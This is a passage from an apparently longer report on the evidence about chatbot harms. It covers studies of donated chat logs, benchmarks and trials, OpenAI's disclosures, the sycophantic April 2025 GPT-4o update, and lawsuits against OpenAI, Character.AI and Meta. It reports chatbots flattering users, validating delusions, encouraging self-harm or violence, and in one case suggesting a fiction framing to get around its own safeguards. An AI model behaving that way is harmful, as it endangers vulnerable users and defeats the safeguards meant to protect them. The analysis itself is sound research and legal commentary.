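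The researchers found sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of those cases, and encouraged or helped with self-harm in about 10%. In another 82 messages, users spoke of violence against others, which the chatbot discouraged only 17% of the time. The paper gives two figures for how often it encouraged violence, 17% and 33%. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message that expressed romantic interest than they otherwise did. One participant died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

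These logs prove that chatbots sometimes fail real people in a crisis, not only simulated ones. They can't show how often, since people joined the study because they had been harmed. The study also has no comparison group of unharmed heavy users, whose chatbots may have flattered them just as much. Without medical records, the researchers could not tell whether a chatbot started a delusion or went along with one the user already had.

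*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same team, turned the logs into a test. The researchers took 589 stretches of conversation from 18 users and had other models write the chatbot's next reply in each. GPT-4o's new replies showed delusional behavior, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming to be sentient, about 50% of the time, compared with 32% for the older GPT-4 Turbo and 16% for the much newer GPT-5.4. Models did worse in longer conversations. When the researchers put 350 earlier messages in front of a conversation, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30% to 41%, which suggests that 20-turn tests make chatbots look safer than they are.

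Outsiders cannot fully explain one discrepancy in the test results. In the original logs, 86% of the chatbots' replies in the chosen passages showed delusional behavior, and most of those replies came from GPT-4o. When the researchers ran GPT-4o again on the same passages, the rate was the 50% reported above. They had picked the passages because the original replies were bad, so a second attempt would look better on average even if nothing had changed. But the original chatbot may also have run on a slightly different version of the model, or had hidden instructions or memories of earlier chats, none of which the researchers could copy. OpenAI could find out how much each explanation contributes.

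### Surveys and randomized trials

Surveys are good for measuring how many people might be at risk. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed a representative sample of 2,028 British adults about their AI use. A third had used it for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so every day.

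Surveys provide much weaker evidence of cause. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports on a study that surveyed users of Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, twice. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently through less contact with other people. As with the follow-up studies of teenagers on social media, something else, such as failing friendships, could explain both the chatbot use and the lower well-being. The researchers also changed their question about companionship between the two surveys.

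The best-known randomized trial is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of OpenAI and MIT. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, and socialized less, even after the researchers adjusted for where they started on these measures.

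This doesn't prove that heavy use makes people lonely, because the researchers did not randomly assign the amount of use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT or the season explains why participants as a whole became slightly less lonely. Voice users ended up a little less lonely than text users for the same amount of use, but voice itself led people to use ChatGPT for longer, and adjusting for something that the treatment changed can bias the result.

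Kirk and colleagues, from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, ran a cleaner trial with 2,028 adults. They altered the internal workings of an open model to make its behavior more or less relationship-seeking, and participants talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. People who used the relationship-seeking versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and wanted future AI companionship more. Their emotional health did not differ from that of people who used the colder versions (the estimated difference was 0.00 standard deviations, plus or minus 0.05). That rules out an average effect as large as the 0.06 improvement in mood from leaving Facebook for six weeks, although the two trials used different scales.

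The best evidence of harm from a recent experiment concerns sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Those who discussed their personal lives with a sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used a neutral one. Both groups spent as much time with other people. The difference is small, but the study compared two versions of the same product. Plaintiffs in the social media cases lacked such a comparison when they tried to blame particular features.

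Other trials found no harm, or some benefit. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks of daily chats with an AI companion to three weeks of word games. According to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the chats had no overall effect on the 183 participants' loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. In the six-week trial in *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), people with a purpose-built well-being app ended up in a better mood than the control group, by about a third of a standard deviation.

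For an ordinary adult who chats for a few minutes a day, the average effect over a month is probably small, and it may depend on the chatbot's design. The people in the donated logs used chatbots far more heavily, and some exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few months. Trials are unlikely ever to cover the cases that matter most in court, because no ethics board would let researchers assign a suicidal teenager to a chatbot they expected to make her worse.

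### What OpenAI has disclosed

Only the companies can count how often such cases occur among all their users, and OpenAI has published some estimates. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a post from October 27, estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some overlap between the three groups. Platformer, a technology newsletter, noted that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.07% meant 560,000 people. By the same arithmetic, 0.15% meant 1.2 million.

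OpenAI does not seem to have published newer rates. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. At an unchanged rate, the 1.2 million would have become 1.35 million, but nobody outside the company knows whether the rate changed. Anthropic has volunteered a broader figure for its chatbot, Claude, estimating that 2.9% of conversations were emotional, such as requests for support or companionship. That figure includes a great many conversations that nobody would worry about.

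OpenAI's percentages depend on how well its software detects rare events. Suppose that 70 of every 100,000 users actually show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the software catches 56 of them but also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the other users. It will flag about 156 people, nearly two-thirds of them by mistake. OpenAI acknowledged that it had to accept some false positives, but its post gives no error rates. False positives were common in the donated logs, where the researchers' software flagged 133 messages as violent and human reviewers confirmed only 82.

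Even if OpenAI's percentages are accurate, they describe a single moment, so they don't show whether distress was rising or falling. OpenAI also warned that its methods were still changing and that later figures might not be comparable. The percentages have no comparison group, so the rate of suicidal intent among ChatGPT users could be higher or lower than among similar people who don't use it. They also don't show whether talking to ChatGPT left these users better or worse off.

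The same post reports that on a test of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, OpenAI's automated grader judged 92% of the updated GPT-5's replies acceptable, compared with 27% for the previous version. This probably exaggerates the improvement, because OpenAI built its new tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, a safety report that accompanied the update. The old version was therefore bound to score low, just as GPT-4o's original replies were bound to look bad in *DelusionEval*.

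Outside clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, although any two of them agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI estimated that bad replies in real use had fallen by 65% to 80%, but it did not publish the starting rate, so readers cannot work out how many remained.

### Why outsiders cannot count rare harms

An outside research group could not get around these gaps by recruiting its own users, because it would need far too many. Suppose that a new version of a chatbot raises the weekly share of users with signs of suicidal planning from 0.15% to 0.18%. At 800 million users, that is another 240,000 people a week. To detect the rise, a researcher would randomly assign people to the old or the new version and compare the two rates. The standard formula for the number of people in each group is

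n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 0.0015 and 0.0018. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The required sample is about 287,000 people in each group.

Both groups together would be less than a tenth of one percent of OpenAI's weekly users. The largest of the outside trials above had 2,028 participants in its month-long part, and about three of them would show such signs in a given week. By the formula, a trial with 1,000 people in each group could reliably detect an increase only if the rate rose about eightfold, to 1.2%.

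Imperfect detection makes this harder. If half of the flags are false alarms that occur equally often with both versions, a real increase of 20% looks like an increase of 10%, and each group needs about 1.1 million people. A large company can still run that test, but it would measure only changes in what people write to the chatbot, not whether more of them attempted suicide.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

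A company can test a model with enough users and still miss a fault if it measures the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened with an update to GPT-4o, the model that later figured in several lawsuits. The update began reaching users on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. ChatGPT had become so sycophantic that it was validating users' doubts, fueling their anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

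The update combined several changes that had each looked good alone. One trained the model partly on whether users gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some of the expert testers who tried it by hand, however, felt that its behavior was "slightly off". Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the tests that OpenAI used to approve a launch measured it. OpenAI trusted the test results over the testers' impressions and launched the new version. It later called this "the wrong call" and promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behavior block a launch.

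Users liked the update, which isn't surprising. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three unlabeled chatbots, and 55% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Kirk and colleagues found that such preferences fade, with participants rating relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than colder ones after the first session but only 4 points more after the twentieth. A short A/B test of what users like will therefore tend to score flattery as an improvement, however many users it includes.

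### What no test of the finished model can answer

In its account, OpenAI is unusually frank for a company describing its own mistake, but it leaves out much of what a court would want to know. It does not identify the testers who had doubts, quote what they wrote, or disclose who made the final decision or whether anyone argued for a delay. A researcher with unlimited access to the April model could measure its sycophancy precisely but could not learn any of these facts from it.

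Outsiders also cannot test the versions OpenAI rejected. The public received only the combined update, but OpenAI had tested many of the changes separately, so it may well have had a version without the thumbs-up signal and results showing how that version behaved. A plaintiff would need those results to prove that a safer design was available.

The hardest thing to find out is what happened to users afterwards. OpenAI could check whether conversations about self-harm became more common during those few days in April, but its post does not mention doing so. Even the company's records stop when a user closes the window. Someone who never writes again may have recovered, switched to another chatbot or died. An investigator would have to ask the family or get the medical records to find out which.

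## What internal documents have shown about AI products

Lawsuits can reveal what OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update did not, such as who doubted the new version and who decided to launch it anyway. But by late 2026, the suits over ChatGPT had made very little of this public. The complaints rely mostly on users' chats, press reports and OpenAI's published statements. The most revealing internal documents about a chatbot came from Meta, in a case that was originally about predators on Facebook and Instagram.

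### The ChatGPT injury suits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with GPT-4o. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August, quoting chats they had found on his phone. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a later suit, repeats many of those chats. ChatGPT told Adam that it wouldn't try to talk him out of his feelings, and it helped him with a suicide note. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan where someone might find it and stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to leave it.

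If these quotations are accurate, they are strong evidence of how the product behaved, but not of decisions inside OpenAI. In an amended complaint that October, the family alleged that OpenAI had twice loosened its rules on conversations about suicide before Adam died. They had to base this on public material, namely successive editions of the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. Comparing the editions confirms that the wording changed, but only OpenAI's records would show why, or whether any of its staff objected.

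Later complaints have the same gap. Tech Justice Law is a nonprofit that represents many of the plaintiffs. Its *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) opens with "Trying Again Together", the title that GPT-4o gave to a young woman's chats about attempting suicide, and then alleges that OpenAI's "deliberate design decisions" led to her death. The title comes from the product, but the plaintiff hasn't yet questioned the people whose decisions the complaint calls deliberate. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) names ten unidentified OpenAI employees and ten unidentified investors as defendants. California lets plaintiffs who don't know who made the decisions use placeholder names and fill in the real ones later.

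Paul Hebert, who sued in May 2026, alleges that OpenAI left four notifications about suicide unanswered in 2025, Tech Observer reported. This claim would be unusually easy to check, because OpenAI's support records should show whether the notifications arrived, who read them and whether anyone replied.

Most of these cases are now in a single proceeding. A San Francisco judge coordinated 12 of them in February 2026 and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Despite that title, not all of the lawsuits are over a death. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a law blog post, quotes the plaintiffs' motion, which discusses eight cases, five of them involving a death. Those who died were between 16 and 48 years old.

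MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers only in early August. Large coordinated cases seldom get far with discovery before this step, so the first trial is probably a long way off. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits that it expected to become part of the proceeding, including one over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib.

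### The Character.AI settlements

The chatbot cases that had progressed furthest ended without a trial. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had become attached to one of the service's characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The ruling did not decide whether the product had caused Sewell's death.

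The court had scheduled a trial for November 2026, but in January Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms. No jury will see the internal documents in those cases, and the public is left with the allegations and the companies' denials.

Kentucky sued Character.AI that same month, in the first state suit over a chatbot. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), by lawyers whose firm defends companies in such investigations, summarizes the allegations. Kentucky alleges that one child mentioned an intention to die by suicide more than 50 times and nobody alerted her parents. It also alleges that Character.AI "intentionally modeled" its characters to simulate friendship, empathy and trust. A family can support the first allegation with the child's chats, but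 proving the intent alleged in the second would take design documents or testimony.

### The state suits against OpenAI

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It alleges that OpenAI and Sam Altman deceived consumers about ChatGPT's safety and reliability, and that the product is a public nuisance. The footnotes to the complaint's 171 paragraphs of background and facts cite advertisements, news articles, outside studies, other people's lawsuits and testimony from a trial in Elon Musk's lawsuit. None cites a document that the state itself obtained from OpenAI. The passages about Adam Raine come from his parents' complaint, so they don't independently support its claims.

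Some of the studies Florida cites don't adequately support its claims. For example, it cites the month-long trial by OpenAI and MIT to corroborate a claim that teenagers develop a kind of addiction to chatbots, but that trial enrolled adults and did not randomly assign how much they used ChatGPT.

Florida alleges that OpenAI moved up the May 2024 launch of GPT-4o to the day before a Google release and replaced months of safety testing with one week. This is the complaint's most important claim about decisions inside OpenAI, and the Raines make much the same one. Former employees have supported part of it in the press. One told reporters that the company planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". The Florida Attorney General also alleges that Altman overruled staff who had asked for more time. The complaint gives no source for this, and the employee's remark doesn't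 mention Altman.

Even if all of this is true, it doesn't show that longer testing would have protected Adam. The staff who complained of a "squeezed" process belonged to a team that tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with building weapons. A few more weeks of those tests might have revealed nothing about how the model would respond to a suicidal teenager over several months. OpenAI updated GPT-4o repeatedly between its launch and Adam's death eleven months later. A plaintiff trying to connect a rushed review to his death would need the reviews of the versions he used, and of the memory feature that let ChatGPT draw on his past conversations.

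Florida has better, though second-hand, evidence that OpenAI sometimes bypassed its own safety procedures. The state alleges that in December 2022 Altman assured OpenAI's board that a safety panel had approved features of the forthcoming GPT-4, and that the board then learned the panel had not approved some of them. The following year, Altman allegedly told a colleague that another model didn't need a safety review, citing legal advice. When someone asked OpenAI's general counsel about this, he replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression". The reply is a quoted document, but the complaint takes it from an article in *The New Yorker*, without the surrounding messages.

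Florida also quotes OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 as evidence that the company knew of the danger. In the report, OpenAI warned that the model might give advice on committing crimes. OpenAI published that warning, which weakens any claim that it concealed the danger. Florida can reply that parents read advertisements rather than technical reports. But the state would have a much stronger case if it found a risk that OpenAI discussed internally and left out of its publications.

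The case stalled early over which court should hear it. OpenAI moved it to federal court, arguing that Florida's references to a federal children's privacy law raised federal questions. On July 10 the state asked the judge to send it back to state court, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). In September Florida asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development while the suit continues.

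Eight more states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts on October 14, 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached some users to harm themselves or others. Several of their demands go well beyond chatbots. Arkansas, for instance, wants a court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work, according to Stan (2026), in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*.

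Eight states have sued OpenAI using New Mexico's approach to Meta. New Mexico's award had by then grown to $942 million, after a judge added $567 million in August. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a Platformer report, explains that the suits rest mainly on consumer protection law, so they may depend on whether judges and juries believe OpenAI told the truth about its product. Claims of deception depend even more on internal documents than injury claims do. Arkansas alleges in its 73-page complaint that OpenAI knew of serious risks while it sold ChatGPT as suitable for teenagers. But neither the Platformer report nor the Associated Press report on the suits mentions any quotation from an internal OpenAI document.

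OpenAI responded that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, skills or productivity (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). These numbers also come from internal data, and OpenAI chose which ones to release. A few teenagers could use ChatGPT far more than the average. If 97% of teenage users spent 10 minutes a day on it and 3% spent two and a half hours, the average would be about 14 minutes. A teenager who uses ChatGPT for homework may also confide in it later that night. Discovery could produce the full distribution of use, including use after midnight.

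### What came out in Musk v. OpenAI

So far, the sworn evidence about OpenAI's leadership has come mostly from a suit unrelated to injured users. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI in 2015 and now runs a competitor, accused Altman and the company of betraying its nonprofit mission. The case went before a jury in the spring of 2026. Because the dispute depended on what OpenAI's leaders had intended and whether they had been honest, Musk's lawyers could ask about the board's decision to fire Altman in November 2023, which led to questions about safety.

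The most widely quoted trial exhibit was the private diary of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had to read parts of it to the jury. In entries from 2017, he asked himself what would take him to $1 billion and considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company. The entries are excellent evidence of what one founder privately wanted, but he wrote them five years before ChatGPT existed, and they have little to do with how the company later tested its models.

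Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI board member, told the jury that by November 2023 Altman had created a "toxic culture of lying", and that the board had little confidence that it was getting honest information for its decisions. This matters for product safety because a board can't do much to stop an unsafe launch if it can't trust what management tells it. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had made a similar accusation in a memo to the board, writing that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying". Lawyers questioned him about the memo in a deposition, where he acknowledged that some of what he had believed came second-hand from Mira Murati, another executive.

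Florida was quoting McCauley's testimony within a month. None of the testimony shows how ChatGPT affected anyone, and courts may not admit all of it. US courts generally bar evidence of a person's character when a party offers it to show that he behaved the same way on another occasion. A judge in an injury case could therefore exclude a claim that Altman often misled the board in 2023, but admit evidence that he misled it about the review of the model the plaintiff used.

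The trial may help later plaintiffs most by showing them what to look for. It showed that OpenAI had a safety panel, that the board once asked for proof of the panel's approvals, and which executives discussed them. Lawyers who know this can ask for those approvals by name and propose whose files to search.

### Meta's messages about AI companions

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 over the danger to children from predators on Facebook and Instagram. Meta had not yet released its AI companions, chatbots with personalities that users could befriend or flirt with. Discovery later also turned up emails and messages from early 2024 in which staff argued over what these companions should be allowed to do with minors. A state filing that quoted these messages became public on January 26, 2026, shortly before the trial, and Reuters described it in detail.

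In January 2024, Meta's head of child safety policy, Ravi Sinha, objected to letting adults create romantic AI companions that posed as minors, which he considered neither advisable nor defensible. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed because such companions sexualized minors.

In February, an employee relayed Mark Zuckerberg's view that AI companions should not have explicit conversations with younger teenagers and that adults should not have romances with underage characters. According to notes of a February 20 meeting, Zuckerberg also wanted Meta to be less restrictive than staff had proposed, to present the policy as a matter of choice and non-censorship, and to let adults have racier conversations about sex.

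In March, two employees discussed parental controls. One wrote that they had "pushed hard" for a way for parents to turn the chatbots off, but that leaders of the generative AI group had refused and called it Zuckerberg's decision. They also mentioned work on romantic chatbots that would be available to users under 18. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, worried in an email that teenagers might use the companions mainly for sexual conversation. He asked whether Meta really wanted its products to be known for that, and predicted a backlash.

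New Mexico argued that Meta, driven by Zuckerberg, had rejected its safety staff's recommendations. Meta accused the state of cherry-picking and said the documents showed that Zuckerberg had ruled out explicit companions for younger users and underage romantic characters for adults. Each side has a point, because they are describing different decisions. Zuckerberg seems to have accepted two of the limits that concerned staff most, but the off switch was rejected. The evidence that Zuckerberg rejected it is third-hand, from an employee who reported what the AI group's leaders had said about him, and the state's filing cited no message that Zuckerberg wrote.

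These quoted documents are good evidence that Meta's senior safety staff gave specific warnings and that Meta considered a specific safeguard. They also suggest the safeguard was feasible. Meta announced parental controls for its AI characters in October 2025, about a year and a half after the employees' exchange, and suspended teenagers' access to the characters in January 2026. The messages do not show how many teenagers had sexual conversations with a companion or whether any were harmed as a result. The New Mexico jury's verdict against Meta was not a finding about the chatbots.

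Other evidence about Meta's chatbots reached the public without discovery. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies about internal Meta documents that had authorized its chatbots to flirt with children as young as eight, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025). Reuters had obtained the documents through a leak, and Meta confirmed that they were genuine and removed the passages. Reporters had also tested the chatbots by posing as teenagers and found that some would engage in sexual role-play, though these tests could not have revealed that employees had asked for an off switch a year earlier.

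### Documents that AI companies probably have

The list below is an inference about what documents AI companies are likely to hold, most of which nobody has produced in public. There is good reason to expect that they exist. OpenAI has described an A/B test, doubts among its expert testers and software that detects conversations about suicide. In internal messages, Meta staff objected to a product and proposed safeguards for it. Investigators evidently expect such records too, since New York's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on user engagement and retention, minors, older users and internal policies, according to the Miami Herald's *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says*.

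| Document | What it could prove | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A/B tests on retention | That a warmer or more flattering version kept people chatting longer, and that the company knew | Whether the extra time hurt anyone |
| Launch reviews | Which risks staff tested for, what failed and who approved the release | Whether a delay would have fixed the problem |
| Staff objections | That a particular manager received a particular warning on a particular date | Whether the warning was right |
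| Counts of flagged conversations | How many users the company believed were in crisis, and whether the number rose after an update | How many flags were false, and what happened to the users |
| Rejected safeguards | That a safer design was available, what it would have cost and why the company turned it down | Whether it would have saved this user |
| Decisions on memory and persona | Whether the company wanted the chatbot to seem like a friend, and what it expected this to do to users | Which feature did the harm, unless someone tested them separately |

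Staff objections are easy to overrate, though they would probably get the most press coverage. At a company with thousands of employees, somebody will have doubts about almost every launch. A warning before a harmful release is stronger evidence if staff rarely gave such warnings, or if their earlier ones had usually proved right. To judge this, a court would need to see the objections to launches that turned out well, and a plaintiff has little reason to look for those.

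Experiments on ChatGPT's memory feature, which OpenAI turned on by default, could be far more informative. Companies often keep a small group of users on the old version of a product for months after a launch to measure the long-term effect. If OpenAI had withheld memory from a random 1% of its 800 million weekly users, the group would have contained 8 million people, nearly 30 times the number needed to detect a rise in signs of suicidal planning from 0.15% to 0.18%. If those signs were clearly more common among users with memory, that would be better evidence of general causation than anything now public about chatbots. Equal rates would give OpenAI a strong defence. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it kept such a group.

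A missing document can matter too. A plaintiff could argue that OpenAI was careless because it did not run a sycophancy test before the April 2025 update. The missing test would be much less useful for proving deception, which usually requires showing what the company knew, because OpenAI had no test result to hide.

### What would answer the companies' defences

OpenAI filed its answer to the Raine complaint in November 2025, and it contains most of the defences that chatbot companies are likely to use. OpenAI argued that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use, and that the family had quoted the chats selectively. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

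About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users died at that rate, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect, and many would have discussed their distress with it. So a few dozen cases can't show that ChatGPT raises the risk of suicide. An internal experiment could show this if users randomly assigned to one version of the model had more crises than those assigned to another.

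The dispute in an individual case would still depend on that person's life. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI asked the Raines for a list of the people who attended Adam's memorial and for photographs, videos and eulogies. Many found the request callous, but the company's lawyers were probably looking for witnesses to other causes of his death. Mathias Habib's lawyers say he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. Tech Justice Law made these claims in a press release, and OpenAI will be able to test them in discovery. In California, a troubled history does not defeat a claim if the product was a substantial factor in the harm.

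OpenAI's misuse defence rests on its terms, which require users under 18 to have a parent's permission and forbid anyone to use ChatGPT for self-harm or to bypass its safeguards. The Raines allege that ChatGPT itself suggested a way to bypass the safeguards, by telling Adam that it could discuss suicide methods for a story. A manufacturer generally has to allow for misuse it can foresee, so the best evidence against this defence would be an internal estimate of how many minors used ChatGPT without permission, or a report that users often bypassed the safeguards by claiming to write fiction. If OpenAI had looked for this trick and found it rare, the defence would be stronger.

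OpenAI also points to safeguards that it added later, including parental controls in September 2025 and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. These came too late for someone who died in April 2025. US courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later fix to prove earlier negligence, because that would discourage companies from improving their products. They may allow it as proof that the fix was feasible, if the company disputes that. An earlier, dated proposal for such safeguards would be far more damaging. If an engineer had built working parental controls in 2024 and a manager had shelved them because they reduced teenagers' use, the later launch would look less like diligence. But if the controls had failed in testing and engineers had spent a year repairing them, the same dates would support OpenAI.

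Some defendants also argue that they could not have known what a user would do. OpenAI makes this argument in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, where it says it had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Its records should show whether software flagged the gunman's account before the shooting and whether an employee looked at it. An automatic flag that nobody read would show that the company could have noticed him, but a note from an employee who had read the conversations would show that someone did. Whatever the records show, judges will have to decide whether the company had a legal duty to call the police and whether the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes.

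The complaint that quotations are taken out of context is the easiest to check, because the rest of the conversation usually exists. Florida alleges that ChatGPT never refused to take part in Adam's discussions of suicide, while OpenAI says ChatGPT referred him to help more than 100 times. Both could be true if ChatGPT gave him a crisis line number and then continued the discussion. OpenAI filed fuller transcripts with its answer, but under seal. To judge internal messages fairly, a reader would want to see the replies, the final decision and any later study of the same question. In Meta's case, that means the AI group's explanation for refusing the off switch and anything Zuckerberg may have written about it.

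## What conversation logs, model versions and source code can prove

Emails and meeting notes show what a company's staff knew and wanted. An AI company also holds detailed records of what its product did. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to hurt herself, its developer may well have every word of the conversation, the time of each message and the version of the model that wrote the replies. Older product cases mostly lacked such records. After a heater burned down a house, for example, investigators had to rely on the wreckage and the survivors' memories.

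The injured person's log proves what the chatbot told her. Families often have part of it already, as the Raines did from their son's phone. The company's copy can also include material that never appears on a user's screen, such as safety flags, details a memory feature carried over from earlier chats, and the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives the model before a conversation starts). A log can't show who was typing on a shared account.

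A sample of many users' logs can show how often a chatbot writes a certain kind of harmful reply, and so whether one such reply was typical or a freak accident. A single log can't show this. Experts who have the exact model version, its system prompt and its settings can also give the model the same conversation up to the harmful reply and have it write the next message again. Because chatbots choose their words partly at random, experts need many reruns, such as a thousand, to estimate the rate of harmful replies. If 300 of 1,000 new replies encourage self-harm, the original was typical. If none do, the true rate is probably below 0.3%.

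Even a low rate of dangerous replies can matter in a long conversation. If a chatbot has a 0.1% chance of giving one at each turn, the chance of at least one in 500 turns is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%.

Experts can also change one thing at a time, for example by turning off memory or adding a safeguard that the company rejected. If the harmful replies then stop, that is strong evidence that the design produced them. But nobody knows what the teenager would have written after a different answer, so experts can test only one reply at a time, and a rerun cannot show that she would have lived.

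### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

The main precedent on access to chatbot logs comes from copyright law. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had trained AI models on its articles without permission and that ChatGPT reproduced some of the text. Other news publishers brought similar suits, which are now before Judge Sidney Stein in New York. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles the discovery disputes.

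The publishers wanted users' conversations because a chat that repeats an article is direct evidence of copying. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes how hard it was to get them. The publishers say they had sent OpenAI a litigation hold letter, but learned only in November 2024, almost a year into the case, that it had not been preserving the logs. OpenAI replied that a broad duty to preserve chats would conflict with privacy laws and its promises to users.

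On May 13, 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted themselves. Sam Altman responded by publicly calling for a kind of "AI privilege" for conversations with chatbots. Stein upheld the order in June. In the autumn the parties agreed to end the general duty to save new logs as of September 26. OpenAI still had to retain the logs it had already saved and keep saving those connected with web domains the publishers had identified. The order came about two weeks after OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, so some deleted chats with that version were probably already gone.

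The parties also had to decide how many logs the publishers could examine. OpenAI compresses old conversations for storage, and it said it could not search their text without first decompressing billions of them. The two sides therefore agreed to use a sample. The publishers proposed 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million, and then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. The publishers chose the conversations themselves from a list that showed metadata for each chat, such as its date, but not its text.

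In October 2025 the publishers demanded the whole sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI (2025) objected that, by the publishers' own estimate, only 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were likely to be relevant, or 200 to 1,200 of the sample. It offered to find those with search terms. It argued that the rest were the private chats of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, and who might have asked about their immigration status or drafted a letter to a partner. It cited a 2010 appeals court decision that stressed the privacy of innocent people after a lower court had ordered the disclosure of their irrelevant wiretapped calls. The comparison is imperfect because ChatGPT users can see that the service saves their chats, while people on a tapped phone don't know they are being recorded.

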